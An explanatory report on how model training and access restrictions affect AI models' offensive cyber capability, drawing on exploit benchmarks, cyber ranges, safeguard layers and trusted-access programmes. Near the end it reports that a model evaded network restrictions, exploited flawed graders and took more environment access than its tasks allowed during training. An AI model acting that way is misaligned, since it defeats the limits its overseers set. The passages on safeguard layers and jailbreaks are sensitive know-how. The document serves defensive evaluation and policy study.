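# How training choices and access policies shape what AI models can do for cyberattackers

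## What offensive cyber capability is and what a developer controls

Offensive cyber capability is an AI model's ability to help find, exploit and chain security flaws in software, or to carry out an intrusion into a computer network. The relevant models are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and code. Many now also work as agents that can run commands on a computer, read the output and choose the next step. Security staff use these models to find and fix weaknesses, but attackers can also use them to break in.

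How much a model helps an attacker depends largely on two decisions by its developer, the company that builds it: how to train the model, above all on code, and who may use it and with which restrictions. The effects of these decisions can look alike from outside. If someone asks for a working attack and gets nothing usable, the model may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but the developer has blocked the answer.

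### The stages of an attack

Most attacks rely on a vulnerability, a flaw in software that someone could use to make it do something its owner did not permit. A vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about is called a zero-day. To use a vulnerability, an attacker needs an exploit, a working method of turning it into unauthorised behaviour, such as running the attacker's own code. An exploit usually gives the attacker access to only one unimportant machine. The attacker still has to gain higher privileges, move to other machines in the network (lateral movement) and reach the data or equipment they came for. Old vulnerabilities, careless settings and reused passwords often work as well as a zero-day.

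A hypothetical bug shows why finding and exploiting are different skills. A program keeps a row of ten numbers, in slots 0 to 9, and lets the user choose a slot to change. The programmer meant to reject any slot above 9 but typed 10 by mistake, so the program rejects only slots above 10. A user who picks slot 10 therefore overwrites whatever is stored in memory just after the row. To fix this, a developer must notice that the check allows a slot the row doesn't have, work out which inputs reach the faulty line, and then change one number. An attacker needs the same understanding, but overwriting the memory often only crashes the program. To do more than that, the attacker must also learn what is stored in the neighbouring memory, whether changing it affects anything that matters, and how to control the change despite the protections in modern systems.

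Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by a research group that tracks AI progress, warns against conflating the ability to find flaws with the ability to exploit them, and test results support this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model, includes a test in which models searched open-source programs for memory flaws and tried to exploit them. Grades started at 0.2 for crashing a program and rose with the model's control over what the program wrote and where, up to 1.0 for hijacking its execution. Opus 5 scored above zero on 79.4% of the targets, and Claude Mythos 5, a stronger model that Anthropic reserves for selected users, did so on nearly the same share, 80%. But Mythos 5 reached the top grade on 13 targets and Opus 5 on only 4. Those counts are small, though Anthropic found a similar gap in exploit writing when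 it tested both models on flaws in the Firefox browser.

Attackers and defenders both use the skills of finding and exploiting flaws. For defenders, a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real, which spares maintainers from investigating false alarms. Epoch AI credits such proof for part of the low false-alarm rate of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic released only to selected partners.

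Small additions can also turn a defensive request into an offensive one. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that starts with a request to scan a private codebase for syntax errors, which would help an attacker very little. Scanning for common security vulnerabilities instead could give an attacker a start. If the user also asks for an exploit for each vulnerability, the model does the main technical work of an attack. In the last version, the model also looks for exposed targets on the internet and runs the exploits against them, leaving the user with little to do.

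### What training decides

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection that includes public code, and so absorbs programming languages, common mistakes and published accounts of old vulnerabilities. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, an automatic check scores each attempt, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Coding suits this method because a computer can run the program and test whether it works. Practice on long coding tasks teaches a model to read unfamiliar code, guess at the cause of a fault, test the guess and keep going after a failure. Vulnerability research involves much the same work, so one would expect a model that gets better at coding to get better at hacking too, even if nobody intended it.

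Anthropic's account of Opus 5 fits that expectation. The company did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks, yet Opus 5 beat its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on the cyber tests Anthropic reported. Anthropic thinks the skill likely comes from general improvement, and it gives the same explanation for Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model. This is plausible but hard to check from outside. Anthropic describes the training data only broadly, as a mix of public internet material, other datasets and model-generated text. A clean test would require training the same model twice, once with security tasks and once without, which is very expensive at this scale. Even a model trained without security exercises can still learn about security from public code and text.

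A developer can instead add cyber-specific training, which is practice on security tasks. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber by further training its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on work such as finding zero-days and building exploit chains. An exploit chain combines several exploits to get an attacker further than any one of them would. The same training made the model refuse less often.

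A developer can try to make a model more willing to help with cyber tasks without also trying to make it more skilled at them, or the reverse. OpenAI trained the previous model in the line, GPT-5.5-Cyber, primarily to be more permissive and did not intend a significant gain in capability, according to its paper *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). The word "Cyber" in a model's name therefore doesn't reliably indicate that the model is more capable than the standard version.

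A developer could try to reduce a model's offensive cyber skill by removing dangerous material from its training data. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models for dangerous abilities, describes early evidence for this approach in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025. Removing certain harmful data sources prevented models from learning some harmful capabilities and preserved benign ones, though AISI says it remains unclear how targeted or effective the technique can be in practice. The approach seems hard to apply to cyber. A developer can remove malware collections, but the reasoning behind the slot-10 bug is ordinary debugging, which companies need their coding models to be able to do.

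### What access decides

An open-weight release is the least reversible choice. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone can download, run and retrain the model. Users can then cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off any monitoring, and the developer cannot patch their copies. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can sell access to the general public, admit only selected partners, or give different customers different permissions, and it can change this policy later.

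On such a hosted model, cyber safeguards work in layers. The developer first trains the model to refuse harmful requests, then adds classifiers, which are separate automated checks that flag or block a request or an answer. For Opus 5, Anthropic runs a check on all traffic that takes little compute and uses the model's internal activity. Whatever this check flags goes to a second language model, and the two results together determine whether to block the conversation. Some systems use a fallback, which sends the flagged request to a less capable model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that blocked requests to Claude Fable 5, a model on general release, go to Opus 4.8, and that the user receives a notice. Other measures apply to the whole account. Developers monitor usage after the fact and ban abusive customers, and OpenAI's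 *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter refusal policy for accounts that the company rates as higher risk.

A developer has to decide what to block, and dual use means that blocking attackers also blocks some legitimate work. Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5 into four categories. It prohibits ransomware, malware and similar work outright. It also blocks "high-risk dual use" work, which includes exploit development and lateral movement, even though professional testers do both every day under contract. It allows some low-risk dual-use work but knowingly blocks a large fraction of it as a safety margin. It means to allow secure coding and routine repair, but the safety margin blocks some of that too.

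A developer can change which uses it allows without changing the model's skill. With Opus 5, Anthropic began letting every user search for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It still blocked the same search in compiled programs, the form in which vendors usually ship software, because attackers more often have only the compiled version.

For the high-risk group, a tester differs from an attacker in who is doing the work and who authorised it. The text of a request is weak evidence of either. Linder and colleagues found that three leading models refused one request and fulfilled another even though both called for identical actions. Developers have therefore turned to trusted access, which places fewer restrictions on users whose identity and purpose they have checked. OpenAI runs two such tiers. Daybreak Blue lifts the system-level filters from general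 models for defensive work, while Daybreak Red gives access to the specialised cyber models. Applicants verify their identity and sign legal attestations, and OpenAI monitors what they do afterwards.

### Ceiling, public reach and trusted reach

One set of weights can therefore have several levels of usefulness to an attacker. The capability ceiling is the best result testers have obtained with safeguards off, good tools and a large budget. Public reach is what an unverified user can obtain from the default configuration, which is the model as an ordinary customer gets it, with all safeguards on. Trusted reach is what an approved user can obtain, and it varies by approval tier.

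The measured "ceiling" is only a lower bound on what the weights can do. AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around one model and raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points without changing the model.

Published scores mostly measure the ceiling or trusted reach. Anthropic switched off its production safeguards for the Opus 5 capability tests. OpenAI says its results for Astra, a later and stronger model, reflect Daybreak Blue access, not the default configuration. Anyone who uses such scores to judge what a new customer can do will overestimate public reach, perhaps by a lot.

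OpenAI measured how often its models comply with requests for advanced work such as exploit chains and authentication bypass. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of these requests by default and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0%. This difference can't be attributed to training or access alone, because GPT-5.6-Cyber was trained differently and is offered to a different audience. The figures also measure only compliance, not success. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can develop a known browser flaw into an exploit, GPT-5.6 Sol under Daybreak Blue did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber in the standard setting, even though it refused nearly all of the requests above.

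Public reach also depends on the user's skill and effort, because safeguards lower it less for a patient expert than for other users. AISI found universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of malicious request, in every system it had tested by late 2025. The effort needed to find them varied widely between systems.

Suppose testers give two models 100 attack tasks (the numbers here are invented). With safeguards off, the strong model completes 80 and the weak one 30. Suppose also that restrictions cut what unverified users can obtain to a tenth of that, and that approved users face no restrictions.

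| | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong model** | Anyone: 80 tasks | Public: 8 tasks; approved users: 80 |
| **Weak model** | Anyone: 30 tasks | Public: 3 tasks; approved users: 30 |

Ranking models by skill puts the restricted strong model above the open weak one, even though an unverified attacker gets almost four times as much from the weak one. Ranking by access reverses the order, which is wrong for approved users and for anyone who steals an approved account or the weights, and it ranks open models scoring 80 and 30 equally. Real restrictions are also less uniform than a flat cut to a tenth. They may stop nearly all exploit writing but leave flaw-finding in source code untouched, so which model helps an attacker more can change from one stage of an attack to the next.

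Anthropic has a real pair of models like this. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 completed 47.0% of a set of multi-stage attack scenarios, while Sonnet 5 completed only 3.3%. Sonnet 5 is generally available, with safeguards like those of the Opus 4 models, but Anthropic first offered Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. An attacker without approval can therefore use Sonnet 5 but has no direct way to use Mythos 5.

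### Two kinds of test

One of the two main ways testers measure these abilities is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task. They hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a system with a weakness, and the model must find and exploit the weakness to read it. Scoring is simple because the model either produces the flag or does not. AISI grades its tasks by difficulty, from non-expert to expert. In several exploit-writing benchmarks, an exploit likewise succeeds only if it retrieves a secret.

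CTFs have two drawbacks. The best models now do very well on them, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests the tasks may be approaching saturation, the point at which a test can no longer separate the leading models. CTFs also test skills in isolation. *CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a security firm that builds such tests, notes that models commonly handle single tasks well but fail when they must put them in sequence or recover from their own errors.

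A cyber range is a simulated network used to test whether a model can carry out a multi-step attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one called "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network that runs from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Testers report how many steps a model completes on average and how many of its attempts reach the end. Both measures are useful because a model can get far on most attempts without finishing any.

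*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper behind AISI's ranges, found that performance also rose with the computing power used on each attempt, with no observed plateau. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, tokens being the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

Ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company network. AISI's have no live defenders, and the system records suspicious activity but does not act on it. The model also starts with a foothold and an objective, so it does not have to choose a victim or break in. A full solve on "The Last Ones" is therefore evidence of what a model can do in small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered. AISI has since added a range, "Doing Life", with anti-virus software on every machine and stricter network settings, though still without live defenders. As of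 July 2026, no model that AISI had tested had completed it, but the best attempt had reached step 22 of 23.

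## Claude Mythos Preview: a leap in exploit writing and a dispute over its cause

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to release it to the public, mainly because of the model's cyber skill, especially at writing exploits. Anthropic had never published a system card for a model that the public could not buy. Much of the evidence compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released to the public in February.

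### The Firefox and OSS-Fuzz tests

In March, Opus 4.6 still looked more useful to defenders than to attackers. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025. The researchers then asked the model to write exploits for the flaws it had found. It produced two that worked, after several hundred runs and about $4,000 in usage fees. The researchers doubted that the model would remain so much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them for very long.

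Anthropic built a repeatable test of exploit writing from 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147. Testers ran five attempts from each group, 250 in all. The model had to exploit Firefox's JavaScript engine, the component that runs code from web pages, to read a secret and copy it to another folder, which JavaScript alone cannot do. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview wrote working exploits 181 times, a success rate of about 72%, compared with 1% or less for Opus 4.6. Another 29 times it got partway, gaining control of the processor's registers.

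Anthropic found that nearly all of the 181 exploits used the same two bugs, whichever crash the model had started from. When testers removed those two bugs, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. Overall, it exploited four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, unreliably. The test setup also lacked Firefox's process sandbox, which limits the damage when an attacker takes over one part of the browser. A real attacker would need a further exploit to escape the sandbox.

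Another of Anthropic's tests covers both finding and exploiting bugs. It uses about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds software random inputs to expose bugs. Anthropic runs each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into these projects and grades the worst crash the model causes, from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program executes next.

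Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 about 100 times and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, at least twice as many as either of the other models. It also reached tiers 3 and 4 a handful of times and tier 5, full takeover, ten times, while the other models never reached tier 5. Ten in 7,000 is still rare, but the ten targets were fully patched and the model had one try at each.

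Anthropic also tested the model on widely used software. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system, and wrote an exploit that lets anyone on the internet take complete control of a machine running its file-sharing service. It did this without human help after the first instruction. An outside company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance. In another trial, Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to use them to take full control of a machine succeeded. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

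Mythos Preview found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but the kernel's layers of defence kept it from exploiting any of them remotely, even after several thousand scans. Outsiders could check little of the work on new flaws when it was published, because maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities and Anthropic therefore withheld the details of the rest.

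### ExploitBench and ExploitGym

In May, two teams led by academics published harder tests that also cover other companies' models. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides exploitation into successive stages. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and Edge. Each model received a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, so it did not have to find the flaw itself. V8 ran with its normal defences on, including an internal sandbox that isolates the memory used by a web page's code.

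The benchmark has 16 separate capabilities in five tiers, such as reading memory at a chosen address. A program checks each of them with randomised challenges, without an AI judge. A model gets 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one action, and three attempts per flaw. Lee and Brumley credit it with everything it achieved across the three. The table lists the rungs from easiest to hardest. (ExploitBench numbers its tiers downwards, so its tier 1 is the top, the reverse of the OSS-Fuzz scale.)

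| Capability shown, out of 41 flaws | Mythos Preview | Best of eight public models |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the faulty code | 41 | 41 |
| Triggers the bug | 37 | 27 |
| Builds exploit components inside the V8 sandbox | 35 | 16 |
| Reaches memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 |
| Redirects the program's execution | 18 | 1 |
| Runs the attacker's own code | 18 | 0 |

The gap between Mythos Preview and the public models is modest for triggering bugs and very large from the sandbox upwards. Only one public model ran its own code, on a single flaw and only with its developer's coding tool. Mythos Preview cost about $204 per attempt, against $51 for the most expensive public model. Lee and Brumley doubt that more turns would have rescued the other models, which stalled with widely varying numbers of turns left.

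Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and passed the transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified the results. Adding a second set of runs, in which the software prompted the model to keep going or wrap up, raises the total to 21 flaws. One of Mythos Preview's exploits also impressed the specialists. Public exploits for the same flaw worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview's was nearly deterministic. It followed a plan that Lee had once discussed with another expert and dismissed as too complex.

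*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested far more flaws with a simpler criterion for success. Of its 898 flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model is given an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to run unauthorised code and retrieve a flag. An AI judge checks that the exploit used the intended flaw. With standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws and Opus 4.6 on 15. Including successful exploits that used a different flaw raises the totals to 226 and 36.

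Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 flaws, but many of them don't allow an attacker to run code at all. The researchers who built the benchmark told Epoch AI that 60 to 70% do, which would put Mythos Preview's success rate on those flaws nearer 27%. When the researchers switched on defences and repeated the successful tasks, Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 of its 157 and Opus 4.6 on none of its 15.

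Anthropic ran the trials of both Claude models, and only a Claude-based judge scored them. Wang and colleagues say that Mythos Preview received adjusted instructions, but Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, describe the prompts as identical. These details could shift the total a little, but they could hardly produce a tenfold difference between two models scored by the same judge.

A model might also have seen published exploits for old flaws during training. Cheng and colleagues reduced this risk in a separate test on smart contracts, blockchain programs that hold money. They used 12 exploits that became public after every tested model's training data ended. With eight tries at each contract, Mythos Preview broke all 12 and took $35 million in simulation, about 75% more than the next-best model.

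### The UK AI Security Institute's first evaluation

These benchmarks start from a piece of software, but AISI also tested what Mythos Preview could do inside a network. In "The Last Ones", a 32-step test, the model must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. It has to map the network, steal credentials, move between machines and work out how unfamiliar programs function. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses AISI's data, groups the steps into nine milestones. AISI gave the model a standard agent setup and Kali Linux, a collection of security tools that professional testers use.

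AISI reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model had solved any task at that level before April 2025. The gain in average steps is much smaller than the gain in exploit writing, perhaps because an intruder in a badly run network can get far by exploiting stolen passwords and old software.

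The range has no live defenders, so these results apply only to weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered. RAND has since cited this evaluation to argue that cyber tests need active defenders.

Mythos Preview failed on a range called "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial control systems. It got stuck on the ordinary computing part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. A later checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. According to Anthropic's summary in the system card, another outside tester asked an early version to break out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, and the model found no new way to do so.

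### How much better it was at finding flaws

Anthropic claimed a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. Epoch AI examined the two claims separately in June and found much better support for the claim about exploiting them. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into a single index and compared each new model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of that trend, with a wide 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Much of the lead comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's ranges and Anthropic's smart-contract test, so the estimate isn't independent of the results above.

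No comparable public test of finding flaws in source code still had room for higher scores. The closest is CyberGym, in which models must reproduce a known flaw from a description. Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.67, a clear gain but much smaller than the jump from 2 exploits to 181.

Epoch AI therefore turned to the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. These increases are weaker evidence than they look, because Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free usage, and a large bug hunt with an older model might have turned up many of the same flaws. The startup AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic showcased. This supports that possibility only weakly, because recognising a flaw is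 easier than finding it in a large codebase.

A better test comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had reportedly already checked the code with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it found more or deeper problems than the earlier tools had. One codebase isn't enough to settle the matter, but the result shows how little was left to find in code that people had already checked heavily with AI.

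Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that it is unclear how much better Mythos Preview is on a fixed budget. Mythos Preview may help most by rating the severity of flaws, so that a maintainer with hundreds of reports knows which to open first. Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

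### Where the skill came from

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have these capabilities. They say the skills followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which made the model better at both repairing software and breaking it. Others suspect that Anthropic added attack exercises to the model's reinforcement learning. Such exercises would suit reinforcement learning as well as ordinary coding does, and there is plenty of free software to practise on. A company that already trains coding agents would also have most of the equipment it needs.

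If Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits came from general improvement, its ordinary coding and reasoning should have improved a great deal at the same time. Any developer whose model reaches the same level of coding should then also get a capable exploit writer, whether or not the developer wants one. If the skill came mostly from direct training, cyber scores should have risen much faster than other scores, and a strong coding model that was never trained on attacks should lag at exploits. Rivals with less powerful models should also be able to catch up quickly by building similar training exercises.

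General ability improved a great deal. On SWE-bench Pro, where models fix real problems in software projects, Mythos Preview scored 77.8% and Opus 4.6 scored 53.4%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the score rose from 65.4% to 82%. The gain was even larger on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after the model's training data ended, where the score rose from 42.3% to 97.6%. Direct cyber training wouldn't explain a gain like that. General improvement could explain the leap in exploit writing, but these scores don't rule out that Anthropic also trained the model on attacks.

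The exploit success rate rose from 1% to 72%, more than any other result, but the size of that jump alone is weak evidence for direct training. An exploit needs many steps to go right in a row, so a fairly small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the success rate. For example, if an exploit takes 30 steps and one mistake ruins it (these numbers are invented), a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in 0.9^30 of its attempts, or about 4%. At 98% per step, it succeeds in 0.98^30, or about 55%, which is more than half the time. Real models can retry a failed step, which makes this effect weaker.

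Another ExploitGym result fits the general explanation. When testers extended the time limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours. One would expect this persistence from a model that had become better at long tasks in general, but long practice on attacks might also produce it.

The best evidence that exploit-writing skill comes from direct training on attacks is the gap between Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. SecurityWeek reported that Opus 5, which Anthropic says it did not train on offensive cyber tasks, lags well behind Mythos 5 at writing exploits but not at finding flaws. That is what one would expect if training on attacks mostly improves exploit writing. But Mythos 5 is also more capable overall, and Anthropic has not said that it trained Mythos 5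 on attacks.

A commentary titled *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter* (2026) offers an explanation that lies between the other two. Coding exercises have flaws, such as a leaked answer or a careless grader, and a model that exploits one gets the reward without doing the task. Training would then teach it to look for weaknesses even without any security exercises. According to the system card, Mythos Preview did behave this way during training. It tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes, succeeded in about 0.01%, and gained more access to its environment than the task allowed in roughly 0.2%. These low rates make it doubtful that this was the main cause, although Anthropic doesn't say how much those episodes influenced the model.

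Anthropic could do a lot to resolve the question by publishing the categories of exercise it used in reinforcement learning, or by letting an outside auditor inspect them. It could also report exploit scores for versions of the model from before and after that stage. So far it has published none of this. The system card attributes the model's unusually large general gains to advances by human researchers but withholds the details. The phrase "did not explicitly train" is also consistent with a general coding curriculum that happened to contain some security work.

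For now, the general explanation looks sufficient for the gains in finding flaws. The cause of the gains in writing exploits is still unsettled, and a mixture of causes seems likely. The cause matters because, if exploit skill comes with good coding, developers can't avoid it by leaving attack exercises out of training and have to rely mainly on access restrictions to limit misuse.

### Project Glasswing

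Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic provided $100 million in free usage for the early work, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

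The terms limit partners to cybersecurity work, such as searching their own code for flaws and running test attacks on their own systems. Within those limits, the model has unusually few restrictions. Anthropic uses classifiers to monitor for misuse but chose not to have them block anything, relying instead on vetting partners. Policy researchers call this approach differential access, as in IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026).

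Anthropic wanted defenders to fix the most important software before models with similar skills became widely available. It also lacked safeguards it trusted to stop misuse if the model were generally released. Its safety policy did not require the restriction.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June, and that Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project. Many of these organisations work in power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

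Sceptics replied that comparable models were already available. By May the public could buy access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which solved 120 ExploitGym tasks compared with Mythos Preview's 157, and did better than Mythos Preview on the kernel tasks. No cyber catastrophe had followed. If attackers can get nearly the same help elsewhere, withholding one model does little to stop them and keeps a useful tool from most defenders.

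The objection is partly right, but the two models were further apart than that score suggests. With defences on, Mythos Preview kept 45 of its ExploitGym successes and GPT-5.5 kept 21, and the gap on ExploitBench was much larger. Epoch AI adds that some of the comparisons in which the models were nearly equal used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one partners received. GPT-5.5's 120 successes also came from approved testers with OpenAI's filters off. When Wang and colleagues switched the default filters back on and used ordinary prompts, the filters blocked every exploit attempt, so the score overstates what the public could do with GPT-5.5.

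The objection is stronger when applied to finding flaws, because public models were already good at this and the restriction withheld much less. Carlini and colleagues urged defenders outside the programme to start with Opus 4.6, which they expected to find hundreds of vulnerabilities at many companies. Glasswing mainly kept reliable exploit writing from the public, and only until rivals caught up.

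That delay does little for defenders if the flaws the model finds are still unfixed when rival models arrive. By June, Anthropic said, defenders were held back by checking reports, telling maintainers and getting patches out, and no longer by finding flaws. Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need access to the most advanced cyber tools, far more than the roughly 200 it had admitted. In October it opened applications more widely through an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three tiers of access, and said it would move the Glasswing partners into one of them.

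## Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5: better coding with cyber training reduced or left out

Two of Anthropic's 2026 models are the closest thing to a public test of whether exploit skill has to rise with coding skill. Anthropic tried to limit cyber skills while training Claude Opus 4.7, released in April, nine days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. It left deliberate cyber training out of Claude Opus 5, released in July. Both models were better at coding than the ones they replaced. Neither release is a controlled experiment, because Anthropic made many other changes between models and disclosed few of them.

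### Opus 4.7: an attempt to hold cyber skills down

In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7's cyber skills were less advanced than Mythos Preview's, and added in a parenthesis that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". "Differentially" presumably means that Anthropic wanted to reduce cyber skills without reducing others, especially coding. It did not describe its method. A developer could filter security material out of the training data, drop security exercises from reinforcement learning, or train a finished model to do worse at such tasks. Anthropic also didn't say whether the experiments worked, or how the model would have scored without them.

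Some coverage treated the attempt as a success. The Decoder wrote that Anthropic "deliberately throttles cyber capabilities", and gentic.news' *Anthropic Opus 4.7* reported that the company had confirmed constraining them. The scores in the table below are less clear. SWE-bench Pro tests ordinary software repair, and CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws. The last row gives the share of runs in Anthropic's Firefox test that ended in a working exploit. Opus 4.7's coding score comes from gentic.news, and its two cyber scores come from Anthropic's system card for the next model, Opus 4.8.

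| Test, safeguards off | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.4% | 64.3% | 77.8% |
| CyberGym | 73.8% | 73.1% | 83.1% |
| Firefox, working exploit | 1% or less | 1.2% | 70.8% |

On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.7's score was about 45% of the way from Opus 4.6's to Mythos Preview's. A proportional gain on CyberGym would have given Opus 4.7 about 78%, but it scored 73.1%, slightly below Opus 4.6. The five-point shortfall is a rough estimate of how much Anthropic's effort lowered the score, and probably an overestimate. Mythos Preview may have been unusually good at security for its level of coding, in which case 78% was too much to expect. Opus 4.7 also scored lower than Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a web-search test unrelated to hacking (79.3%, down from 83.7%), so a benchmark score can drop without anyone intending it.

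The baseline is uncertain too. Anthropic had earlier reported a CyberGym score of 67% for Opus 4.6, and the model's later, higher score presumably reflects a better test setup. Opus 4.7 scored six points above the earlier figure.

The Firefox result is weak evidence about the effect of reducing cyber training, because Opus 4.6 had almost no exploit skill to lose. On ExploitBench, Opus 4.7 showed an average of 3.66 of the 16 capabilities, barely more than the smaller Sonnet 4.6, which averaged 3.17. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi read the system card as showing that Opus 4.7's cyber skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6.

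Anthropic's experiments may therefore have cancelled the cyber gain from better coding, but they did not make Opus 4.7 meaningfully worse at cyber tasks than Opus 4.6. The default safeguards made far more difference. Anthropic found that switching them on cut Opus 4.7's CyberGym score from 73.1% to 7.1% and left every Firefox run with no points. Those figures come from standard benchmark prompts, and a determined attacker might get more out of the model. Opus 4.7 was the first model in Anthropic's plan to try its new safeguards on models weaker than Mythos Preview before releasing strong ones widely.

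### Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5: two mixed results

Cyber scores rose again within six weeks with Opus 4.8, released on 28 May. It reproduced 78.8% of the CyberGym flaws. In the Firefox test, its share of working exploits rose to 8.8%, and the share of runs that got at least partway rose from 35.2% to 68.8%. On ExploitBench it averaged 5.45 capabilities. Only OSS-Fuzz, which tests finding and exploiting flaws in open-source projects, showed no improvement at the upper grades. Opus 4.8 reached the second-highest grade on none of the targets, while Opus 4.7 had reached it on three.

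Anthropic describes Opus 4.8's training data in the same broad terms it uses for its other models, and does not say in its account of the cyber tests whether it kept trying to reduce cyber skills. The recovery might mean that Anthropic stopped trying, or that general improvement outweighed the effort.

Claude Sonnet 5 followed at the end of June. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train this model on security tasks, and the results suggest that better coding does not always bring better flaw-finding. Anthropic reports clear coding gains over Sonnet 4.6, but Sonnet 5 reproduced 52.7% of the CyberGym flaws, compared with 65.2% for the older model. It caused a crash of any kind in 65.4% of tasks, down from 79.3%. Sonnet 5 did better on the other tests. It found a memory flaw in 54.5% of OSS-Fuzz targets, up from 31.6%, and its ExploitBench average rose from 3.07 to 4.18, though it never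 produced a complete exploit.

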